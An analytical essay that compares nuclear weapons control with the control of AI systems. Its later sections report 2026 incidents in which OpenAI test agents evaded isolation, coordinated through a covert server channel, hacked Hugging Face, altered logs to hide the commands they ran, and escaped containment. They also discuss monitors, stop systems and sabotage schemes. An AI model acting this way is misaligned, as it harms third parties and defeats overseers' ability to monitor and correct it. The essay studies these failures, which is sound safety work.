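In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott object that chance events do not start nuclear wars by themselves. Unless a state has built an automatic doomsday machine, somebody must decide to use the weapons. On 27 October 1962, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Both governments could still choose how to respond to these events, which neither had intended.

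Pauly and McDermott replace Schelling's roulette wheel with three human sources of risk. Leaders may overreact to an accident. They may lose control of their own anger, fear or desire for revenge. They may also mistake an act that they or their enemy could not control, such as a local officer's decision, for a deliberate attack. An enemy who knows this can fear a nuclear response even when ordering one would be irrational for the leader.

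This answers a difficulty Powell had raised. If both sides are rational and can keep any strike limited, nothing is left to chance, and a threat of nuclear war again depends on somebody acting irrationally. Pauly and McDermott accept his reasoning and point out that people under extreme stress do act irrationally.

Their claim that Schelling left people out of the theory is less convincing. His list of possible causes of war includes panic, madness and misjudgement, and he spends several pages on how decisions in a crisis depend on who happens to be in the room. Their distinction between a leader's self-control and control over others is more useful.

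### How much control simple retaliation needs

Another view is that the mere possibility of a few weapons surviving an attack is enough to deter an enemy. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later called this "existential deterrence". Suppose a state has 50 missiles, and each has only a 5% chance of surviving an attack and reaching a city. If the missiles fail independently, the chance that at least one reaches a city is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Even with ten missiles, it is about 40%, a risk few leaders would accept.

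Decapitation, a strike on the leaders who can order a launch or on their communications, could however stop all the missiles at once. Retaliation can therefore work even if many missiles are unreliable, but it needs at least one reliable way to order a launch, such as predelegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to launch.

Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, writes in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that American forces would deliver devastating retaliation after a Soviet first strike. The response might have been less coherent, especially if the attack had caught the forces off full alert. He adds that planners still worried that generals in an extreme crisis would urge the president to launch on warning or even to strike first. The prospect of retaliation might therefore have been enough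 to deter the Soviet Union but not to reassure the people responsible for it.

Davis thinks the United States could now safely wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack. He would therefore limit launch on warning and predelegation to periods of high alert, and require a second official to agree to any first use. If he is right, much of the speed that makes false alarms dangerous adds little to deterrence.

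Other nuclear threats need far more control. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) contrasts simple retaliation against preselected targets with the plans of Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which might use a few nuclear weapons to stop an opponent with stronger conventional forces. During an intense war, their leaders would have to follow the battle, know which of their own weapons had survived, order a limited strike and judge its effect. They would also have to be able to negotiate afterwards, so that the enemy could tell whether stopping its advance would end the strikes.

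Such a force could lose that ability long before it lost the ability to retaliate. American air campaigns usually begin by attacking radars, communications and leadership bunkers, and some states use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces. Leaders who fear losing contact with their weapons may disperse the weapons or let local commanders use them, as Pakistan plans to do early in a crisis.

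### Waltz, Sagan and new nuclear states

Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether new nuclear states would control their weapons well enough. Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. He thought a state could deter attack with only a few weapons, as long as an enemy could not be sure of destroying them, and that a small arsenal was easier to hide and guard than a large one. He also argued that even a brutal or reckless ruler wants to stay in power, and so has every reason to keep the weapons safe and avoid provoking nuclear retaliation.

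Sagan answered that organisations, not states, handle nuclear weapons. He argued that stable deterrence between new nuclear states requires three conditions: the stronger state must not attack while its rival is still building its first weapons, both must then build forces that can survive an attack, and those forces must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. He expected the habits and self-interest he had found in the American forces to endanger all three.

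Waltz and Sagan were partly arguing about different things. Waltz explained why leaders would want control, while Sagan's point was that wanting it might not be enough. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already pointed out in 1958, in an article that Narang and Sagan discuss, that keeping forces alert, dispersed and mobile protects them from a deliberate attack but makes an unintended war more likely. The kind of small arsenal Waltz described is easy to guard in one building but much harder to guard on trucks moving around the countryside.

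Narang and Sagan add that rulers with few checks on their power want nuclear weapons more than other leaders, but usually have weaker institutions for building and running them. They also doubt that all the newer nuclear states feel secure enough for Waltz's logic to apply. North Korea may fear that an American attack could destroy its whole arsenal, and Pakistan may fear the same from India. In a crisis, a government with that fear may feel it must use its weapons or lose them.

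India, Pakistan and North Korea have not used nuclear weapons in war, which is what Waltz would have expected. But their record is short enough that it also fits the risk Sagan feared, and outsiders can't check Sagan's claim in these states' archives the way he checked it in American ones.

### India's missile in Pakistan

India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. The missile, widely identified as a BrahMos cruise missile, flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistani territory and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said it was unarmed and had been in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes. It damaged some property but killed nobody.

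Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India acknowledged it the next day, blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. Indian newspapers later reported, citing a court case, that the crew had left the missiles' connectors plugged in during the move.

Pakistan protested to India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, demanded a joint investigation and complained that India had taken two days to explain the launch. Prime Minister Imran Khan said that Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. Bloomberg News reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but stopped because something about the launch seemed wrong. If so, Pakistani officers reasoned much as Petrov had, since a single unarmed missile made little sense as an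 attack.

Waltz's supporters can point out that a missile from India, a nuclear-armed rival, landed deep inside Pakistan and no fighting followed. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid a war, and Pakistan waited for an explanation. India also kept control of its nuclear weapons in the sense that mattered most, because the missile carried no nuclear warhead.

Sagan's supporters have a better claim about the launch itself. A professional force under strong political control fired a missile into a nuclear-armed neighbour because its personnel did not follow procedure. The delay in explaining the launch is also worrying, because an explanation is most useful in the first few minutes. The National Security Archive cites the case as evidence that such an accident could lead to a wider conflict.

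The peaceful outcome is weaker evidence of how Pakistan would have reacted in a crisis. In February 2019 India bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory, the first time one nuclear power had done this to another, according to Narang and Sagan. A stray missile during that week would have looked much more like an attack. The accident therefore supports Sagan on control over devices and people, and modestly supports Waltz on control over escalation in a quiet period.

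India's accidental launch also shows that such an accident is useless as a threat. India gained no concession from Pakistan, because Pakistan had not caused the launch and no concession would have made another one less likely.

### Devices, people and escalation

Deterrence needed only limited control over the weapons. Enough of them had to work, or at least the enemy had to think so, and the W47 warhead shows that this belief could persist after weapons had become unreliable. Protecting weapons against fires and crashes mattered mainly for other reasons, above all the safety of people nearby. Such protection would have mattered to deterrence if accidents had been so frequent that restraint no longer seemed safe, or if either side had mistaken an accident for an attack.

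Deterrence depended more on control over people than on control over the weapons themselves. Somebody had to be able to order retaliation, and crews had to be willing to obey. Officers who fired without orders would have punished an enemy that had held back. But simple retaliation did not require civilians to control every weapon closely, as the British submarine force shows. A threat to use a few weapons and then stop requires much tighter control, and no government has tested its ability to carry out such a threat in a nuclear war.

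Complete control over escalation would have weakened some threats. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been certain that they could stop at any point, the blockade of Cuba would have threatened only a nuclear war that one of them was willing to start on purpose. They still needed enough control to end the crisis once they had agreed on terms. Brinkmanship therefore depends on partial control, and leaders cannot measure how much they have.

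All of this assumes that deterrence kept the peace, and the evidence does not establish that. Narang and Sagan set out four possible explanations for why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945: states feared retaliation, no dispute was important enough, a moral taboo or a habit of restraint developed, or there were too few nuclear states for many dangerous encounters. Fear of nuclear retaliation from the victim cannot explain why nuclear powers also held back against countries without nuclear weapons. The other explanations have weaknesses too. For example, many people in several countries have said in surveys that they would support nuclear use, which is hard to reconcile with a strong taboo.

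If something other than deterrence prevented war, the long peace cannot show how much control deterrence needs. The Cuban missile crisis comes closest to a direct test, because the leaders saw the danger growing and then settled. But Khrushchev obtained a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private one that it would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Historians cannot tell how far the shared risk, rather than these promises, led him to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

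## What the nuclear record implies for AI systems that may not obey

The nuclear record suggests that the owners of AI systems should expect to have even less control over them than nuclear states have had over their weapons. A bomb is a passive device that does nothing until the right signals reach it, and its owners still could not fully control it. AI systems, by contrast, can make plans, act on them and react to what people do.

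The argument has three premises: nobody fully controlled nuclear weapons, AI systems are harder to control than the weapons were, and incomplete control leads to disaster. The record supports the first premise if full control means satisfying both halves of the always/never rule. But incomplete control, perhaps with some luck, was enough to prevent any accidental nuclear explosion or known unauthorised use. By itself, the record implies only that control over AI will have gaps too.

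Whether those gaps lead to disaster is a separate question. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

disasters per year = occasions × chance that control fails × chance that a failure is disastrous

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one nuclear weapon a year is in a serious accident, and that each accident has a 1% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, which is always a disaster. That makes 0.01 disasters a year. Suppose also that AI systems carry out ten million tasks a year, exceed their authority in one of every thousand, and cause a disaster in one of every hundred million of those failures. There would be 10,000 failures of control a year but only 0.0001 disasters, a hundredth of the number from nuclear weapons. If one failure in a million were disastrous, the two risks would be equal. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often a failure of control over AI would be disastrous,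 and the history of nuclear weapons provides no evidence about that.

### Officers as a closer comparison than bombs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task, for instance by running commands on a computer. Developers control it mainly through training, instructions, limited access and supervision, so it is more like a missile crew than a warhead. The nuclear states employed many thousands of people who could plan, deceive and disobey, and none is known to have used a nuclear weapon without orders. An argument that starts from the bomb, which cannot act by itself, omits this more encouraging evidence.

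The methods that worked on officers only partly carry over to AI. Armed forces could look into a recruit's past, and officers knew that a nuclear war might kill their families. The two-person rule also depends on two people who can judge differently, whereas two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. On the other hand, a developer can put a model through the same situation a thousand times, read much of the reasoning it writes down, and retrain it, which no commander could do with an officer. There is probably no general answer to whether AI is harder to control than a nuclear force.

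The implications for AI also depend on what "control" means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, as the United States did when it lost control of two bombs over Goldsboro but not of its nuclear policy. Writers on AI usually use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that a system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot promptly stop or correct it.

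### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

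OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using 898 exercises. In each one, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some exercises were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. But some found that they could use an internal server that supplied software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of some of its servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

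The agents did not need to do any of this to pass, because they had worked out the hidden strings within hours. But some had read a paper about the test and assumed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the answer. Although OpenAI had never installed such a check, they put most of their effort into ways of defeating it, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Unlike a bomb, an AI system can change its behavior in response to a safeguard. At Goldsboro, the presence of the arm/safe switch did not change the forces that acted on it. In July 2026, a safeguard that did not exist changed the agents' behavior for the worse. Anyone who adds a check to an AI system has to consider how the system will behave once it has information about the check.

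### Readiness, neglected warnings and secrecy

Some of the causes of the incident are familiar from the nuclear programme. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do. The Air Force had a similar reason for wanting a switch that bypassed one of the B61-5 bomb's two safing components, since using both interfered with the job. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software of its ordinary ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

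OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. According to OpenAI, such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Like the extra weight of insensitive explosive on a submarine missile, this is a burden that a developer may be reluctant to accept while a rival is close behind.

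In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this pressure to get much worse between governments. They recall that before the first atomic test, when physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control rather than fall behind. Their prediction is hard to dismiss, because the Strategic Air Command kept sealed-pit bombs on airborne alert when its own engineers could not say how dangerous the bombs were.

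In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the server, incidentally erasing the messages. Those in charge of the response did not know how significant the messages were, so the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

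About six weeks passed between the first sighting and the renewed activity. The SRAM missile stayed on alert bombers until 1990, about 16 years after Glenn Fowler's 1974 letter of warning. The reasons for the delays also differed. Fowler's warning reached the right officials, who resisted it, while at OpenAI the people who made the decision lacked information that their colleagues had. The OpenAI case is closer to the Vandenberg missile test during the Cuban crisis, which went ahead because the leaders in Washington did not know about it.

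Secrecy has been less severe than in the nuclear programme, where Stevens's history took eight years to get through declassification. OpenAI published a long account on 26 August, six to seven weeks after the attack. But CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over a German website for programmers in the spring and used it as a forum, and that this became known only in September.

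OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and did not examine the earlier training incidents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it let them quote the agents' reasoning verbatim only thirty times. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered that a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour.

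### How an agent can defeat several barriers

Safety figures for nuclear weapons assumed that barriers fail independently, so a shared cause of failure, such as a crash, could make those figures wrong. An AI agent can be a worse shared cause because, unlike a fire, it can look for the weakest barrier. If one barrier stops it, it can try something else, and what it learns there may help it past the next.

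Communication between agents makes the problem much larger. Suppose that three barriers protect a system, that 1,200 agents each try every barrier once, and that each try has a one in a thousand chance of success. Only the number of agents is real; the other figures are illustrative. If the agents work separately, one of them has to get past all three barriers, and the chance that any of them does so is about one in 800,000. If they share every discovery, they need only one success at each barrier. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, at any given barrier and about 34% at all three.

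The real agents were less efficient than this because they got in one another's way and some refused to take part. But the calculation shows why OpenAI's failure to keep them apart mattered so much, and why a developer cannot determine how strong a barrier is by testing it against one agent.

Agents can also corrupt the evidence that people use to supervise them. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The changes were small, but a log and a monitor that reads that log are a single source of evidence, which the agent may be able to alter. The investigators faced a similar problem, because they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

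The agents also showed how a two-person rule could fail. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent noted in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. To launch, a missile officer needs both a colleague's agreement and a valid order, which the colleague cannot supply.

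Other agents wrote that the activity was unethical and withdrew, so the agents did not all fail together. But most refusals had little effect because, unlike an officer under the two-person rule, an agent could not stop the others by withdrawing.

### Normal accidents theory applied to AI

The agents' use of a software server as a message board fits Perrow's idea of parts that combine in ways nobody foresaw. The server and each agent's isolated computer worked normally, but together they let agents communicate when they were not supposed to be able to.

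The later stages fit Perrow's term less well, because it assumes that everyone was trying hard to be safe. By July someone at OpenAI had already seen the channel, and monitors that might have caught the attack were not running. In that respect the incident is closer to the Patriot shootdowns, where exercises had revealed the problem before the war.

Perrow's theory may also be too optimistic about AI. It assumes that faults coincide by chance, so a dangerous combination of two rare faults is very rare. But an agent can search for dangerous combinations and use them as soon as it finds them. The OpenAI agents linked several previously unknown security flaws, each of which might have stayed harmless for years on its own.

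Leveson's approach, which treats safety as keeping a whole system within set limits, has attracted more interest among people who study AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use it to list ways people might lose control. They point out that an AI system may control some process while people are trying to control the AI, and that harm can follow even if every part behaves as intended. So far they have worked out only a simple case, leaving systems with several agents for later. They also say their method does not address how to make an AI system's goals match its owners'. An engineer could use it to notice that the security team lacked information about the message board, but not to work out how to train an agent that would decline to use such a board.

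### Locks on model weights and chips

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. Proposals to lock weights and chips therefore resemble permissive action links (PALs).

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such locks for chips. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays, and shut down if it had left its permitted country. It could require a new coded authorisation at intervals, so a stolen chip would eventually stop working. It could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a secret data centre.

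| | Permissive action link | Lock on weights or chips |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps from an outsider | A working weapon | A working model, or the means to run one |
| When it is open | After an order to release weapons | During ordinary use, often all day |
| If a thief gets past it | The owner has lost one weapon | The owner may still have the original and not notice |
| Limits on what happens once it is open | None | Few |

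The last row matters most. A PAL restricts who can use a bomb, which is nearly enough because an unlocked bomb does the same thing whoever sets it off. An AI system, however, may do something none of its authorised users intended. In July 2026 OpenAI was running its own models for its own purposes, so a lock that checked who was using them would have been open throughout.

A weapon's exclusion region is a closer nuclear comparison for limits on conduct. OpenAI's isolated test computers worked on the same principle. Both needed an opening, the weapon for the power that fires its detonators and the computers for software. The weapon's designers guarded their opening with two strong links, whereas OpenAI had connected its opening to a complicated server with undiscovered flaws. Afterwards, OpenAI set out to build controls so that a single break-in would not be enough to give an agent internet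 access.

Locks are still useful against theft, which could lead to a loss of control if the thieves removed a model's safeguards. But sharing lock technology with a rival may be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex a safety technology is, the more trust sharing it requires, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. He therefore warned about proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A rival may also refuse the technology despite having much to gain from it, as the Soviet Union did with American PALs in 1971.

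### Pauses, corrections and the stop system

An AI developer can test its systems far more often than a government can test a nuclear force. Sandia's engineers could burn circuit boards, but nobody could stage hundreds of nuclear crises and retrain the participants. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, and they saw kinds of failure that its tests before release had missed. OpenAI suspended access and found that one cause was that models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which it corrected with further training. It also added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user.

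After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold when the pause ended, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that the agents had hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

A second pause followed in September. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agencies said they had found no sign of harm. Several other AI companies have also disclosed incidents.

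TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions. The headline adds that a "kill switch failed". The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that a monitor detected the contact. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

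OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Before a model produces output for a research task, the software that runs it requires permission from Control Room, which denies it if someone has stopped the task. Because the software stores permissions for a short time, a stop can take up to 35 seconds to work. CNews relays the question of how much damage an agent could do in that time, and how long the monitors would take to notice it. The time to notice is more important, since the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July and OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July.

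If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it works again. A nuclear force could not adopt this rule, because an enemy could then prevent retaliation by destroying the control centre. OpenAI also expects staff to pause flagged activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A president with 30 minutes' warning of missiles has no option that is safe whether the warning is true or false. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time, so a company can tolerate many false alarms.

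This advantage may shrink. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economies and armed forces to become so dependent on AI that switching it off would do great harm. Owners would then want their AI systems to keep working through attacks and faults, as nuclear planners wanted their weapons to, and the always/never dilemma would apply fully to AI.

Testing has limits too. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that design their own successors with no people involved. They argue that developers could not repeatedly test the later stages of this process, because one failed test might be a disaster. If they are right, developers could learn from many small failures and still have no practice with the largest danger.

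### Whether the incidents were near misses

The agents got into Hugging Face and took data, so for the company the attack was not a near miss. It could still count as a near miss for some larger disaster if a barrier held that might have failed, but the attack does not seem to have ended because a safeguard worked. Wijk and colleagues report that activity fell after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and they do not know why so many stopped then. The damage stayed limited largely because the agents were pursuing test scores. That was lucky, because no one had arranged it as a protection.

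Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for judging such events. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. On this scale the Hugging Face attack was a deviation. They warn that treating small events as full loss of control could make people sceptical of the real danger, much as loose talk of near misses has done with nuclear weapons.

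OpenAI lost control for a time under the narrower definition, because the agents acted against its intent and it could not promptly stop actions it had not noticed. It did not lose control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires "no clear path to regaining control".

The incident is more informative than most nuclear near misses because it provides numbers. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the exercises. About 1,200 joined the message board, and about 58% of those took part in the attack. The agents often had impossible tasks and lacked the usual safeguards, so these proportions don't measure the risk from an ordinary product. Researchers can also run the same models again under other conditions, whereas no government is known to have tested other officers with Petrov's alarm. But the models, like officers in a simulator, may behave differently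 because they know they are being tested. The OpenAI agents referred in their reasoning to how the test would score them.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Many experts think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and collected the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general technology with uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies play a large part in developing it. Experts disagree much more about the dangers of AI than about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that AI changes so quickly that an agreement could be out of date by the time governments signed it.

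Sceptics can also object that the nuclear record, which contains no accidental nuclear explosion, might as easily support confidence in careful engineering. Many of the worst nuclear risks came from demands that few AI systems face, such as keeping bombs in the air around the clock or deciding within minutes whether to retaliate. Civil aviation may be a better model, since it became very safe by investigating crashes and correcting their causes. AI developers can do the same as long as most failures are small.

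A milder reading of the 2026 incidents is that they show poor test design. OpenAI had given the agents broken exercises, asked them to hack and left off its usual protections. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). On this reading, a sensible company can prevent a repetition without any theory of machines that disobey.

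This case is strong against reasoning from bombs to AI, because the two differ too much in purpose, speed and reversibility for anyone to estimate the probability of an AI disaster from the nuclear record. The objection about readiness is weaker, because companies under competitive pressure had already left out safeguards and restarted tests before they understood a warning. The milder reading of the attack is also only partly reassuring, because agents can cause harm without hostile aims and someone will make another mistake in designing a test.

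Hatz replies to the sceptics that comparing even very different things can be useful. A comparison can supply concepts, show which policies failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. We also learn something if we find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Her defence is convincing for ideas such as common-cause failure, which engineers can check for in any system, but less so for policies that assume rivals will behave as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

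### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues make the most ambitious use of nuclear strategy. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain or lose control of an AI system far more capable than people, so each would sabotage a rival's project that came close to either outcome. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

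The sabotage would escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a project's training, then to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, the proposal calls for states to make their readiness to sabotage well known, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals can tell an ordinary service from a dangerous project. The proposal compares this with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences and kept each superpower vulnerable.

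A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a nuclear one, because a state can disable computers without inviting its own destruction, but sabotage is also a much milder punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning the AI race at 100 and would lose 10 if a rival wrecked its project. It will hold back only if the chance of sabotage is above about 91%, where the expected gain (0.09 × 100) roughly equals the expected loss (0.91 × 10). In the earlier nuclear example, one percentage point of added risk was enough. If the rival threatened a wider war in which the government would lose 1,000, a chance of about 9% would be enough, but the scheme would then depend on the danger of war that it was supposed to avoid.

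Sabotage also has to come before the rival succeeds, so the attacker must act on intelligence about a project that may be less advanced than it seems. This partly resembles launch on warning, although a cyberattack is slower and its damage is easier to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend methods of sabotage that leave few traces, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. A government can therefore mistake sabotage for an accident and learn nothing about its rival's resolve, or blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

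Verification is another weak point. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet missiles by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has an equally objective test for a dangerous AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly because states could not verify it. Their own scheme also requires states to know what their rivals are building, but it relies on espionage, which they consider easy against most AI companies.

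In a study that Hatz discusses, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear powers accepted joint limits on the spread of weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other and saw a benefit in restraint. AI powers would similarly need a shared idea of a stable balance. The study finds that they do not have one, which suggests that agreement on limits may be some way off.

MAIM also requires "rational actors" to control dangerous AI, which raises Sagan's objection to Waltz. A government may have strong reasons to avoid losing control of an AI system, while the team that runs it has tight deadlines and incomplete information. A threat of sabotage could push the government to supervise its companies more closely, but it would not have made OpenAI's security team aware of the messages in May.

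### Threats and promises about a system nobody controls

The threat in MAIM does not depend on control over AI, because a state can sabotage a data centre with its own people and software. A state that threatens to use an AI system as a weapon does need control over it. An enemy may doubt that the system will attack when told to, which weakens the threat, or that it will stop once the enemy complies, which removes the reason to give in. Schelling's theory allows a threat to include a risk that nobody fully controls, but the risk has to end when the other side complies, and a state that cannot switch its system off cannot ensure that it will.

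Promises about AI attacks are harder still to make. A government can promise not to order an attack, as it can with nuclear weapons, but it cannot honestly promise that an AI system will not attack unless it can reliably prevent that. The victim would also have to decide whether an attack was deliberate, as Pakistan did when India's missile crashed near Mian Channu. India took two days to explain that launch, but it knew at once that the missile was its own. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with an attack that had begun on 11 July, and two hostile governments might not have waited nine days for an explanation.

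A state can still make promises about what it controls. It can agree to stop a training run, admit inspectors, warn anyone whose systems its agents have entered and pay for the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let rivals stop a project together. These would give each side some protection even if neither trusted the other's ability to manage its own system. The switch would also be a new target, because any person or AI system that gained access to it could shut down a rival's project or try to disable the switch.
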